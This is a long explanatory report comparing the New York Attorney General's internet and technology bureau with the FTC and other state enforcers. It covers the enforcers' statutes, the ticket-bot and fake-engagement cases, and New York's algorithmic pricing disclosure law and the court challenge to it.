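# The New York Attorney General's Technology Bureau Compared with the FTC and Other State Enforcers

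## The offices and their legal powers

The Bureau of Internet and Technology is a team of lawyers in the New York Attorney General's office that investigates online fraud, data breaches and other harms done through software. The office is a general law-enforcement agency, and the main powers the bureau uses belong by statute to the Attorney General.

Several federal and state agencies regulate online business in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, polices unfair and deceptive practices nationwide. Each state's attorney general enforces its own consumer laws, and California also has a separate agency for privacy alone. Their jurisdictions overlap, so several of them can pursue one company over the same conduct. Each office's power depends on what its statutes let it demand and whether it can make a company pay.

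### From the Internet Bureau to the present unit

New York went to court over internet sales before it had a well-known internet unit. In *People v. Lipsitz*, which FindLaw reproduces, Attorney General Dennis Vacco used ordinary consumer fraud and false advertising laws against a magazine-subscription seller, in a case the judge called "apparently of nationwide first impression". Vacco's successor, Eliot Spitzer, had an Internet Bureau by September 1999, though its exact founding date is unclear. That month Spitzer offered businesses the bureau's help with e-commerce law and online privacy, according to the Business Council's *At Annual Meeting, Spitzer outlines joint effort for e-commerce* (1999).

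The bureau's early work often paralleled the FTC's. Both New York and the FTC opened inquiries when the advertising company DoubleClick began matching its records of web users with a database of offline purchases, as Parker (2000) reported in *DoubleClick Discloses New York State Inquiry*. New York's inquiry was informal, and DoubleClick provided information voluntarily. A few years later, the bureau investigated spyware, software that installs itself without proper consent. Investigators set up three personal computers in a storeroom in Spitzer's Manhattan office, spent months visiting websites that offered free downloads, and checked the hard drives for anything unwanted, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Spyware may be New York AG's next target*.

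An early comparison by the Center for American Progress and Center for Democracy and Technology (2008) found that state attorneys general had brought 11 spyware cases in three years, the same number as the FTC. It singled out New York and Washington for penalties tougher than the FTC could impose. The 11 cases are the total for all the states, so the count doesn't show how New York compares with the FTC. The point about penalties is more useful, because the gap in remedies has since widened.

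*Internet Bureau*, an undated page from the office's website, describes how the unit, under its old name, took complaints from the public, mediated disputes between shoppers and online sellers, and drafted legislation. The unit had its current name by June 2018, when *A.G. Underwood Announces Appointment Of Kim Berger As New Internet And Technology* (2018) placed it in the office's Economic Justice Division and named Berger, a former federal prosecutor, as its head.

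Little is public about the bureau's size. A 2025 recruitment notice from the Office of the New York State Attorney General, *Assistant Attorney General*, was for lawyers with at least five years of litigation experience and offered a salary of $81,159 to $173,265, plus $3,400 in location pay. It listed their duties as investigating, negotiating settlements, litigating, doing consumer outreach and drafting legislation. It gave neither a headcount nor a budget, and no figure for either has turned up elsewhere.

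In November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, the state's law on developers of advanced AI, and lend technical expertise to investigations across the office. ASSET is in the same division as the bureau and will work closely with it, but it has its own head, Cristy Phillips, and the office was still hiring for it, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Some AI cases that would once have gone to the bureau may now go to ASSET.

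### From subpoena to lawsuit

A New York case usually starts with a complaint, a news story or the office's own testing. The company may cooperate, as DoubleClick did. If it doesn't, the Attorney General can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, without first filing a lawsuit. Executive Law section 63(12) and General Business Law section 349 both grant this power in nearly the same words.

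The investigation can last years. The decision in *People v TEI* (2016), the case against the business once called Trump University, describes an inquiry into for-profit schools in early 2011, a subpoena that May, and a court proceeding in August 2013. The case illustrates the procedure but is not evidence of the bureau's own work.

Most companies would rather settle than be sued. Subdivision 15 of section 63, published by the New York State Senate as *General duties* (2025), lets the Attorney General accept an "assurance of discontinuance" instead of filing a lawsuit. The company promises to stop the practice and may agree to pay for the investigation. If the office later sues, proof that the company broke its assurance is prima facie proof that it broke the underlying law, so the company loses on that point unless it rebuts the evidence. The same section mostly bars the office from directing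 settlement money to causes of its choice, but the office may direct restitution to identified victims.

If talks fail, the office can go to court under section 63(12). Allen and Vacco (2024), in *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12) and its Potential Impact*, on Businesses, date the provision to 1956 and note its recent use against nursing homes and debt relief companies. (Vacco is the former Attorney General who brought the Lipsitz case.) The provision covers "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business, and its definitions are generous:

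- "Fraud" includes deception, concealment, false promises and unconscionable contract terms.
- "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so a single misleading web page with two victims can be enough.
- "Illegal" is not tied to any particular statute, so the office can use section 63(12) to enforce laws that say nothing about the Attorney General.

On five days' notice, the office may ask a judge to stop the conduct and order restitution and damages.

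Section 349 is the state's general consumer protection law. It does not require repeated conduct, and it covers both out-of-state businesses that sell into New York and New York businesses that sell elsewhere. The Attorney General can seek an injunction and restitution under it. A companion provision, section 350-d, allows civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (New York State Senate, *Civil penalty*, 2023). During a market disruption that leads the governor to declare an emergency, the ceiling for violations of section 349 rises to $15,000 or three times the restitution owed, whichever is greater. The number of violations matters more than the ceiling, since an online practice can produce thousands in a day.

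The office can also seek new laws, with its lawyers drafting bills for legislators to introduce. The New York State Senate's print of the bill that became the FAIR Business Practices Act, *Fostering affordability and integrity through reasonable (FAIR) business practices act* (2025), has the words "at request of the Attorney General" beneath the sponsor's name. This establishes that the office had a role in the bill, but not that the bureau did.

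### What the FAIR Business Practices Act added

Until 2026, section 349 banned only deceptive practices, so a company could make it hard for customers to leave without violating the law, as long as it told them the truth. The FAIR Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, extended the ban to unfair and abusive practices, effective February 17, 2026.

An act is now "unfair" if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people could not reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The wording closely follows the FTC Act's test, and the statute gives "substantial injury" its federal meaning.

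Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349* (Public.Law), an act is "abusive" if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a term or condition of a product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of understanding of the risks or costs, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act for them. According to DLA Piper (2026), this definition comes from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Act and very few states have anything comparable. The federal concept was built for lenders, but in New York it applies to any business, including apps and online shops.

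The Act's two new categories of unlawful practice carry the existing maximum penalty of $5,000, because Section 350-d already applied to any practice that the consumer protection article declares unlawful. The maximum can rise to $10,000 when the victim is a senior citizen, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026).

Gibson Dunn also wrote that the Act gives consumers a private right of action, a right to sue on their own behalf, to seek restitution for their losses. If that refers to the new categories of unfair and abusive practices, it is wrong. The enacted text lets private persons sue only over *deceptive* acts or practices, which they could already do. They can recover actual damages or $50, whichever is greater, with limited extra damages for willful violations. An early version of the bill would have let consumers sue over unfair and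 abusive practices too, but DLA Piper recounts that legislators dropped the provision to secure passage. Gibson Dunn's quotation of the "unfair" test also differs from the enacted wording, which suggests that the firm was working from an earlier draft.

Hochul signed a follow-up law on March 27, 2026, that ended any remaining doubt. She had approved the original on condition that the legislature narrow it, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act*. The New York State Senate's text of the follow-up, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), inserts the word "deceptive" a second time, so that private suits cover only a "deceptive act or deceptive practice."

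The same amendment also narrowed the Attorney General's powers. It restored the "consumer-oriented" test, which the original Act had abolished. Under that test, courts apply section 349 only to conduct that affects consumers at large, not to private contract disputes. The amendment also removed language that would have counted injuries to businesses and nonprofits as grounds for an unfairness claim, and it lengthened the usual pre-suit warning to companies from five business days to ten calendar days. Summaries from January 2026, before the amendment, describe a broader law than the one now in force.

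Only the Attorney General can use the new powers, so if the office declines to bring an unfairness case, no consumer can bring it instead.

### The FTC's reach after AMG Capital

The FTC's main tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. It resembles section 349 as now amended, except that it has no "abusive" category. The two laws differ more in their monetary remedies.

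For decades the FTC got refunds for consumers by suing in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes a "permanent injunction". Judges read that phrase as including the power to order repayment. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading. The Court held that an injunction stops future conduct and that Section 13(b) does not let courts order a company to return money it has already taken.

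The FTC still has a slower route to refunds under Section 19. If a company broke a specific FTC rule, the agency can sue for refunds directly. If the company broke only the general ban in Section 5, the agency must first win an administrative order, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. For example, if a website tricks people into a subscription in a way no existing rule covers, the FTC can quickly get an order to stop it but must go through two proceedings before anyone gets a refund. New York can seek both the order and refunds in a single petition, because sections 63(12) and 349 each expressly mention restitution. This is probably New York's strongest legal advantage over the FTC, though every state with a similar statute shares it.

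The law provides for five FTC commissioners, with no more than three from one party. President Donald Trump fired the two Democrats in 2025, and Godoy (2026), in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, reported on December 1 that the nominee, Chris Mufarrige, would be the third Republican. That leaves two sitting commissioners, both Republicans. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Supreme Court had meanwhile overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that protected commissioners from dismissal over policy, and confirmed that the president may remove them at will. Even a small commission can still be active, and Godoy lists suits against Uber, Amazon, Live Nation and Dollar General during Mufarrige's time as head of consumer protection.

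A more permissive FTC could also narrow what New York can punish under Section 349, which gives a company a complete defense if its conduct complies with FTC rules and statutes as the FTC or the federal courts interpret them. Section 63(12) contains no such defense, so the office has good reason to plead both sections.

California and Texas have built their enforcement around privacy statutes. California's Attorney General sues under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), while the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known publicly as CalPrivacy, writes the rules and can impose fines itself. Texas put a dedicated privacy team inside its Attorney General's consumer protection division.

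| Office | Founded | Main law | Power to make rules | Power to fine | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York bureau | By September 1999 | Executive Law 63(12); General Business Law 349 | None general; the office has it where a statute grants it, as for children's social media feeds | Through a court, up to $5,000 per violation of section 349 | None found for the bureau |
| FTC | 1914 | FTC Act, Section 5 | Yes, by a slow procedure unless Congress provides a faster one | Through a court, over $50,000 per violation of a rule, an order or certain statutes; none for a first breach of Section 5 alone | About 1,300 staff in late 2024; $425.7 million for fiscal 2024, for the whole agency |
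| California Attorney General's privacy unit | 2012 | CCPA and general consumer law | Wrote the first CCPA rules; the power then passed to CalPrivacy | Through a court, $2,500 per CCPA violation, or $7,500 if intentional or involving minors, before inflation adjustments | None found for the unit |
| CalPrivacy | 2020, by ballot measure | CCPA; data broker law | Yes | Directly, at the same CCPA rates | At least $10 million a year under the ballot measure; no staff figure found |
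| Texas Attorney General's privacy team | 2024 | Texas Data Privacy and Security Act; biometric and consumer laws | None under the 2024 privacy act | Through a court, up to $7,500 per violation of the privacy act and $25,000 under the biometric law | None found; the office said at launch that the team would be among the country's largest |

New York's bureau is by far the oldest of the state units, and the laws it enforces are the least specialized. It has mostly had to apply old bans on fraud and deception to new technology, while California and Texas have statutes that specify what a company must do with personal data. But a general ban doesn't need to be amended when a new kind of scheme appears.

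### Who gets the credit

New York press releases are issued in the Attorney General's name, whichever unit did the work, but a credit line near the end can show which unit handled the case. Internet News' *N.Y. AG Takes on Privacy Fight With Gratis* reported that the office's suit against Gratis, which it accused of selling its users' data, was credited to a lawyer in the Internet Bureau under its chief, Ken Dreifach. A similar line in a 2026 housing case covered by NY Carib News names the Housing Protection Unit.

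The bureau should be credited with a case only when a source names it. If the source names another unit, the credit should go to that unit, and if it names none, to the Attorney General's office as a whole. Statutes should be credited to the legislature and governor who enacted them, even when the office asked for the bill. For example, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act is a New York first, but the bureau did not enact it.

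## Ticket bots and fake online engagement

The bureau's work in this field is most clearly credited in the case of *Obstructed View*, a report on concert tickets that the Attorney General's office published in January 2016. The report followed a long investigation into why New Yorkers struggled to buy tickets at face value. The bureau prepared it with the office's research department, according to Talk of the Sound's *A.G. Schneiderman Announces Findings of Investigation into Consumer Abuses* (2016), which reprints the official announcement.

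### How ticket bots worked

A ticket bot is software that buys event tickets faster than people can, or evades the seller's limits on purchases. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2021) against Just In Time Tickets, a broker in Great Neck, New York, describes the process in detail:

1. The broker entered the tickets it wanted and the price it would pay, and the program searched Ticketmaster's websites for matches.
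2. The program reserved every match automatically. Nobody else could buy a reserved ticket until its clock ran out, so the bot kept fans away even from seats the broker never bought.
3. The broker's owner chose which reserved tickets to buy. The program filled in saved account and credit card details, and it got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to prove that a buyer is human.
4. To get around limits per customer, the broker spread its purchases over hundreds of invented or borrowed identities. It used more than 436 Ticketmaster accounts, 320 names and 450 credit cards. It also used proxy services to hide its IP address, the number that identifies a computer online, and went through over 12,500 of them.
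5. The broker resold the tickets on other sites, often at a large markup.

On December 8, 2014, one broker's bot bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 show at Madison Square Garden in the first minute of the sale. Two bots bought 15,087 tickets to twenty of the band's concerts that day, according to Reuters' *What New York’s Attorney General Thinks About Ticket Bots* (2016). Brokers resold tickets at an average of 49 percent above face value, and sometimes more than 1,000 percent above.

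Bots were only part of the problem. *Obstructed View* found that on average just 46 percent of tickets went on sale to the general public. The announcement described the other 54 percent as reserved for "insiders", which overstates it. Artists, venues and promoters held back 16 percent, but the remaining 38 percent went to pre-sales, some of them open to anyone with a particular credit card. The figures come from top-grossing shows, so they are weak evidence about ordinary shows at small clubs.

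### New York's settlements

By May 2017 the office had settled with 15 businesses for $7.1 million. The total came from three rounds:

- In January 2016, two brokers agreed to pay $145,000.
- That April, six more agreed to pay $2.76 million, as CBS New York's *NY Reaches $2.76 Million Settlement With 6 Brokers* reported.
- In May 2017, another six agreed to pay $4.19 million, according to Indian Time's *NYS A.G. Announces $4.19 Million in Settlements with 6 Companies* (2017). A seventh company, Componica, had written software to defeat CAPTCHAs and agreed to stop.

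Prestige Entertainment, the buyer of the 1,012 U2 tickets, paid $3.35 million, nearly half of the total. It had used at least two bots, along with thousands of credit cards and Ticketmaster accounts.

Not all 15 businesses were accused of using bots. The office accused the first two, and Top Star Tickets in the last round, only of reselling without a license. Fortune (2016) noted that a broker could also break the law without running its own bot, by colluding with someone who did.

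New York banned ticket bots in 2010, but only with civil penalties. After *Obstructed View*, the legislature made it a class A misdemeanor to use a bot intentionally, to keep an interest in a bot operation, or to resell tickets knowing a bot had bought them. The change took effect in February 2017, according to the law firm Proskauer (2017).

New York acted early against ticket bots, but federal prosecutors acted first. In 2010, prosecutors in New Jersey charged the operators of Wiseguy Tickets with wire fraud and computer crimes. The operators had used bots to buy more than a million tickets. New York's bot settlements came six years after the charges.

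### New York's part in the BOTS Act

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in December 2016. It lets the FTC and state attorneys general sue people who get around a ticket seller's controls.

Attorney General Eric Schneiderman had lobbied for a federal ban on ticket bots. In his *Prepared Statement for the Record* (2016), he told a Senate subcommittee that one bot user had annual revenue of more than $40 million. A broker like that could pay a New York penalty out of profits from states where bots were still legal, so that, in Schneiderman's words, "the states without bans subsidize illegality in states with bans."

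Schneiderman's testimony may have changed the law's wording. The Senate bill covered bots "on an Internet website of a ticket issuer", and he asked senators to include phone apps and outside platforms. The enacted law covers any "Internet website or online service that is used by the ticket issuer", which is close to his request, though others may have asked for the same thing. Congress did not adopt the criminal penalties he called for.

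House members had introduced a bill called the BOTS Act by 2015, before *Obstructed View* came out, so New York didn't originate the idea. But it supplied evidence while Congress was deciding, and of the federal measures in this section, the BOTS Act is the most likely to have passed partly because of New York.

### The same brokers again

The FTC brought its first BOTS Act cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed. The cases were against Just In Time Tickets, Concert Specials and Cartisim, all of which had already settled with New York. Cartisim, formerly Ebrani Corporation, had settled as Presidential Tickets. All three companies gave the same business address in Great Neck.

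The Justice Department, which filed the cases for the FTC, called the defendants "recidivists". The table is based on the department's complaints, the FTC's announcement and New York's settlement figures.

| Company | Signed New York settlement | Paid New York | Tickets bought from January 2017 | Resale revenue | FTC judgment | Payable to FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert Specials | July 2016 | $480,000 | 82,925 | $13.7 million | $16 million | $1.57 million |
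| Just In Time Tickets | February 2016 | Part of a $2.76 million group settlement | 48,451 | $8.6 million | $11.2 million | $1.64 million |
| Cartisim | July 2016 | $125,000 | 24,478 | $3.8 million | $4.4 million | $0.50 million |

The judgments totaled more than $31 million, but the FTC suspended all but $3.7 million, or about 12 percent, because the defendants could not pay the rest. If they resold tickets at the 49 percent average markup reported in *Obstructed View*, about $8.6 million of their $26 million in revenue was gross profit, more than twice what they paid the FTC.

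New York's settlements with these three companies failed as deterrents. According to the Department of Justice, Concert Specials was using a bot by January 2017, six months after it promised in an assurance of discontinuance to stop. New York didn't announce that settlement until May 2017. The alleged bot use continued until at least May 2019, well after New York's criminal penalties took effect.

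Just In Time Tickets agreed with New York not to use bots to buy tickets at all, but Concert Specials and Cartisim agreed only not to use them for "events in New York", according to the Department of Justice's complaint against Cartisim. Using bots to buy tickets to an Elton John concert in another state might not have broken that clause. A second clause, against keeping an interest in or control over bot software, had no such limit, so the companies may have been in breach anyway. The federal complaints mention no New York action to enforce any of the three assurances.

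The cases against three repeat defendants support Schneiderman's argument that brokers treated civil penalties as a cost of doing business. One bot user had written that only the risk of criminal charges would make him stop. The three cases can't show how the other 12 businesses behaved.

### FTC ticket cases since 2025

The FTC did not sue under the BOTS Act again until August 2025, when it brought a case against Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker. The company allegedly used thousands of fake accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in about a year, including seats for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. According to TheWrap's *Feds Sue Maryland Ticket Reseller Over Price-Gouging Scheme*, it spent about $57 million on the tickets and resold them for about $64 million, which works out to a markup of only about 12 percent.

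Key Investment Group had sued the FTC first. It argued that the FTC was wrongly applying ticket limits to a whole company instead of to each person, and that this reading would put nearly every Fortune 500 company in violation (Hypebot, 2025). The FTC still listed its own case against Key Investment Group as pending in January 2026.

This dispute matters because the BOTS Act forbids anyone to "circumvent" a control that enforces ticket limits, whether or not they use a bot. New York's assurances dealt with automated purchasing software, but the federal law can therefore also apply to a broker who evades limits by hand.

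Elite Events, a Georgia broker, for example, employed hundreds of agents, many of them abroad, and used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with a limit of six per buyer, according to the FTC. *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (Sicurella, 2026) dates the settlement with the company and its owners to July 2026. They must pay $300,000 of the $10.7 million penalty, or less than 3 percent.

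In October 2026 the FTC announced a much larger case. *FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics* (2026) refers to "millions of tickets". WSOC TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) reports more than 18 million tickets and $120 million made from resale.

In September 2025 the FTC also sued Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. It alleged that Ticketmaster advertised strict purchase limits while working with brokers who exceeded them, and collected fees on both the first sale and the resale. Fortune (2025) reported that the suit also accused the companies of advertising lower prices than buyers would pay. Seven states joined the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, And Other Relief* (2025): Colorado, Florida, Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah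 and Virginia. New York did not, although it had joined the Justice Department's separate antitrust suit against Live Nation in 2024.

A judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case in September 2026 (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Live Nation responded that the FTC was punishing Ticketmaster for outside scalpers' abuses (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) lists the case as continuing into 2027.

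Schneiderman had raised much the same complaint in the 2016 testimony, which urged Ticketmaster either to enforce its per-person ticket limits or to admit that it didn't. But there is little sign that New York prompted the recent federal cases. When the FTC announced the Key Investment Group suit, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, credited an executive order President Trump had signed that March.

Both offices have also pursued ticket sellers over conduct unrelated to bots. In 2019, New York got $1.55 million from companies that sold tickets they never owned (Stempel, 2019, *Ticket resellers settle New York charges over inflated concert ticket prices*). In April 2026, the FTC obtained $10 million for consumers from a resale platform that had hidden its fees, according to the law firm Hudson Cook.

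### Fake reviews

Ticket brokers invented customers to get around a limit. Sellers of fake engagement invent them to make a business or a person look popular.

In September 2013 Schneiderman's office announced that 19 companies would pay more than $350,000 in total to settle claims over fake online reviews. Investigators had spent a year undercover, posing as the owner of a Brooklyn yogurt shop with a bad reputation online. They called firms that promised to improve a business's search results, some of which offered to post fake reviews on sites such as Yelp. The firms paid freelancers as little as $1 a review, often in countries such as Bangladesh and the Philippines, and disguised the reviews' IP addresses.

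The 2013 operation was unusually large, but New York had brought a similar case four years earlier. In 2009 Attorney General Andrew Cuomo obtained $300,000 from Lifestyle Lift, a cosmetic surgery company whose employees had posed online as satisfied patients. The FTC brought a comparable case in 2010 but collected no money from Reverb Communications, a public relations firm whose staff had reviewed clients' video games while posing as ordinary players.

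New York therefore seems to have been first, in 2009. The FTC was already revising its endorsement guidance by then, so its case probably came after New York's but did not depend on it.

### Devumi and the FTC's 2024 rule

Devumi was a Florida company that sold followers, likes and views on Twitter, YouTube and other platforms. Many of the followers were automated accounts, and some used the names and photographs of real people without their knowledge.

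The New York Times exposed Devumi before any enforcer did, in an investigation titled "The Follower Factory", published on January 27, 2018. The Times estimated that Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts, which it sold many times over. Schneiderman announced an inquiry the same day.

A year later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a settlement with Devumi and its related companies, which had already gone out of business. They had taken in about $15 million and paid New York $50,000. Florida's Attorney General investigated in parallel and also reached a settlement.

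James's office called this the first finding by a law enforcement agency that selling fake social media engagement is illegal. That appears to be correct, but the finding was part of a negotiated settlement and no judge ruled on it.

The FTC brought its case in October 2019, nine months after New York's. It argued that Devumi had given its customers, such as actors who wanted to look more popular to casting agents, the means to deceive others. Devumi's owner, German Calas, agreed to a $2.5 million judgment and had to pay $250,000 of it, five times what New York got.

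It is hard to credit New York with the FTC's case, because the Times article is enough to explain both cases. Senators Jerry Moran and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC to investigate Devumi soon after the article appeared.

The FTC clearly went further by writing a general rule. In August 2024 it banned fake reviews, including ones written by AI, and the sale or purchase of fake followers and views. The ban on fake followers applies only if the seller or buyer knew or should have known the followers were fake, and only if the followers misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose.

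The rule took effect that October. It lets the FTC seek fines for a first offense, which Section 5 alone does not, so a future company like Devumi would face a much greater risk. New York has no equivalent rule on fake followers.

### The fake net neutrality comments

New York's most original work on fake engagement examined public comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications. In 2017 the FCC asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the policy that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million. In a May 2021 report, *Fake Comments*, James's office concluded that nearly 18 million were fake.

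Investigators subpoenaed the companies involved and used emails, invoices, bank records and submission data to trace batches of comments to their suppliers. The fakes came from both sides:

- About 8.5 million came from a $4.2 million campaign for repeal, paid for by the broadband industry. Marketing companies were supposed to recruit real supporters by offering gift cards and prizes. Most of them instead made up people's consent or copied names from old lists.
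- About 9.3 million supported net neutrality under invented identities. One 19-year-old college student submitted more than 7.7 million of them with automated software.

Three marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million: Fluent paid $3.7 million, React2Media $550,000 and Opt-Intelligence $150,000. Three more settled in 2023 for a combined $615,000. The office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and it did not penalize them.

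Journalists and data analysts found suspicious patterns in 2017, before New York did, but New York appears to have been the first to identify the companies that produced the fake comments and make them pay. It did so with little federal help. In November 2017, Schneiderman complained publicly that the FCC had ignored repeated requests for its records.

No comparable federal penalties seem to have followed. The FTC settled with Fluent for $2.5 million in 2023, but in that case the agency accused the company of tricking people into agreeing to telemarketing calls.

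## Personalized pricing

Personalized pricing, also called surveillance pricing, means using an algorithm and a person's data to set the price that person is offered. A store might charge more to a shopper whose purchase history suggests they won't look elsewhere, or less to one who seems about to leave. In ordinary dynamic pricing, the price changes with supply and demand, and everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price.

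New York's claim to have led on personalized pricing rests mainly on the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which the state enacted in May 2025. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* calls it one of the first state laws to regulate the practice directly. The Attorney General's office has since defended the Act in court and pushed for an outright ban.

### What the Disclosure Act requires

The Act covers any person or business that is based in New York or does business there and sets the price of a specific good or service with an algorithm that uses personal data. When they show that price to a New York consumer, they must display this sentence at or near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

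*N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, as published by Public.Law, defines "personal data" as anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device. A store can therefore use personal data without knowing a shopper's name, for example by tracking the browsing on someone's phone.

Suppose a pharmacy's website normally sells a shampoo for $10. If its algorithm raises the price to $11 for one customer because that customer buys the same brand every month, the pharmacy must display the notice. The notice must also appear next to the price if the algorithm uses a customer's history to lower it to $9. If the algorithm raises the price to $11 for everybody because stock is running low, the pharmacy can leave the notice out, since no personal data was used.

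The Act has several exemptions:

- Insurers and many financial institutions, which other laws regulate, are outside it.
- A business may offer an existing subscriber less than the price in the subscription contract without the notice.
- Taxi and ride-hailing companies may use location data without the notice if they use it only to calculate a fare from the distance and length of the trip.

If the Attorney General has reason to believe that a company is violating the Act, the office must first send a cease-and-desist letter that lists the violations, explains how to fix them and sets a deadline. The office can ask a court for an injunction under the Act only if the company continues the violations after the deadline, and it must give at least five days' notice. The court may then impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, a fifth of the usual maximum for deceptive practices under New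 York's general consumer law. The office doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed.

A company that adds the notice when told to will therefore probably pay no penalty. No penalty under the Act appears to have been announced so far, but the office may have obtained compliance through unpublished letters. The Act leaves other liability intact, so the office could still use its broader fraud powers against a company that lied about its prices.

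When the Act took effect on November 10, 2025, Attorney General Letitia James asked New Yorkers to report companies that left out the notice, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). This is harder than reporting a broken product because a shopper sees only one price and can't easily tell whether other people see a different one.

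### The Instacart experiment

In December 2025, Consumer Reports, the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the news outlet More Perfect Union published the results of an experiment that avoided this problem. They had 437 volunteers in four cities use the delivery service Instacart to look up the same groceries from the same stores at the same time. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and some at as many as five. The highest price for an item was up to 23 percent above the lowest. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost some volunteers $3.99 and others $4.79.

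The groups estimated that such price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That figure is closer to the maximum than to a typical loss, because a family given prices at random will sometimes get the low ones.

The experiment showed that people saw different prices, but not why. Instacart said that its retail partners were running random price tests that did not use personal data. If so, the tests may have been legal in New York without any notice, since the Act covers only algorithms that use personal data. Arguably, the Act still applies, because software that assigns each account to a price group has to recognize the account, and an account identifier is data linked to a consumer. No court seems to have decided whether using an identifier this way is enough to bring the software under the Act.

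Instacart stopped the tests on December 22, 2025, before the Attorney General's office wrote to the company on January 8, 2026, to ask about its pricing. No lawsuit, settlement or penalty resulting from the letter has been found.

The FTC's $60 million settlement with Instacart, also from December 2025, resolved accusations that the company misled people about free delivery and its satisfaction guarantee, and charged for memberships after free trials without proper consent. The settlement was not a penalty for personalized pricing.

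The experiment probably mattered more in the legislature than in enforcement. On December 19, 2025, within two weeks of the experiment's publication, senators introduced a bill to ban personalized pricing (FastDemocracy, *S 8623*). Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork Celebrates Passage of New York’s One Fair Price Act* (2026) links the bill to the experiment, though Groundwork has an interest in doing so.

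### The retailers' First Amendment case

The disclosure law was due to take effect on July 8, 2025, but the National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued James shortly before then. The state held off enforcement while the case was pending, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* (2025).

In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the National Retail Federation argued that the notice violates the First Amendment by forcing retailers to disparage their own prices. The federation called the required sentence "misleading and ominous" and said its members use purchase histories, zip codes and the contents of online carts to help customers save money.

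Courts mainly use two tests to judge a law like this. If the law requires a business to state only uncontroversial facts about its own product, it usually needs just a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, such as informing consumers. If the statement is not purely factual, the government must meet a stricter test by showing that the requirement directly serves a substantial interest. The federation wanted the stricter test, while the state relied on the lenient one.

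In October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal district court in Manhattan, sided with the state and dismissed the case. According to passages from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, the central argument was that the sentence is true whenever the law requires it, because a retailer has to display it only after setting the price with an algorithm that uses the customer's personal data. The federation cited decisions from the federal appeals court in California to argue that a literally true statement can still mislead, but this did not persuade Rakoff.

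The federation's complaint about the notice's tone is reasonable. The notice is the same whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price, and a shopper may assume it was raised. But the law doesn't stop a retailer from adding a few words to say that the price is lower than usual.

The federation had appealed by the end of October, as MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling* (2025) reported. A legal group supporting it argued that Rakoff had used the wrong test and that New York had never shown that these prices harm the public, according to WLF's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026). The second argument depends heavily on the first, because the lenient test requires much less proof of harm. The New York Attorney General filed the state's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) in February, and EPIC, a privacy group, supported it a week later in its *Brief of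 the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026). The Second Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the appeal yet, and the notice remains mandatory in the meantime.

### Who moved first

In 2024, under then-chair Lina Khan, the FTC ordered Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and six other firms that advertised pricing tools built on customer data to explain how the tools worked. It published findings in January 2025, four months before New York enacted its law on personalized pricing.

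The FTC based those findings on answers from companies that supply pricing tools. Such answers are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how often stores use them. *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Genn, DiResta and Williford, 2026) may therefore go too far in saying that the findings confirmed that the practice was widespread. The technology trade group NetChoice later told the FTC that it lacked evidence of "a widespread problem", as MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026) reported.

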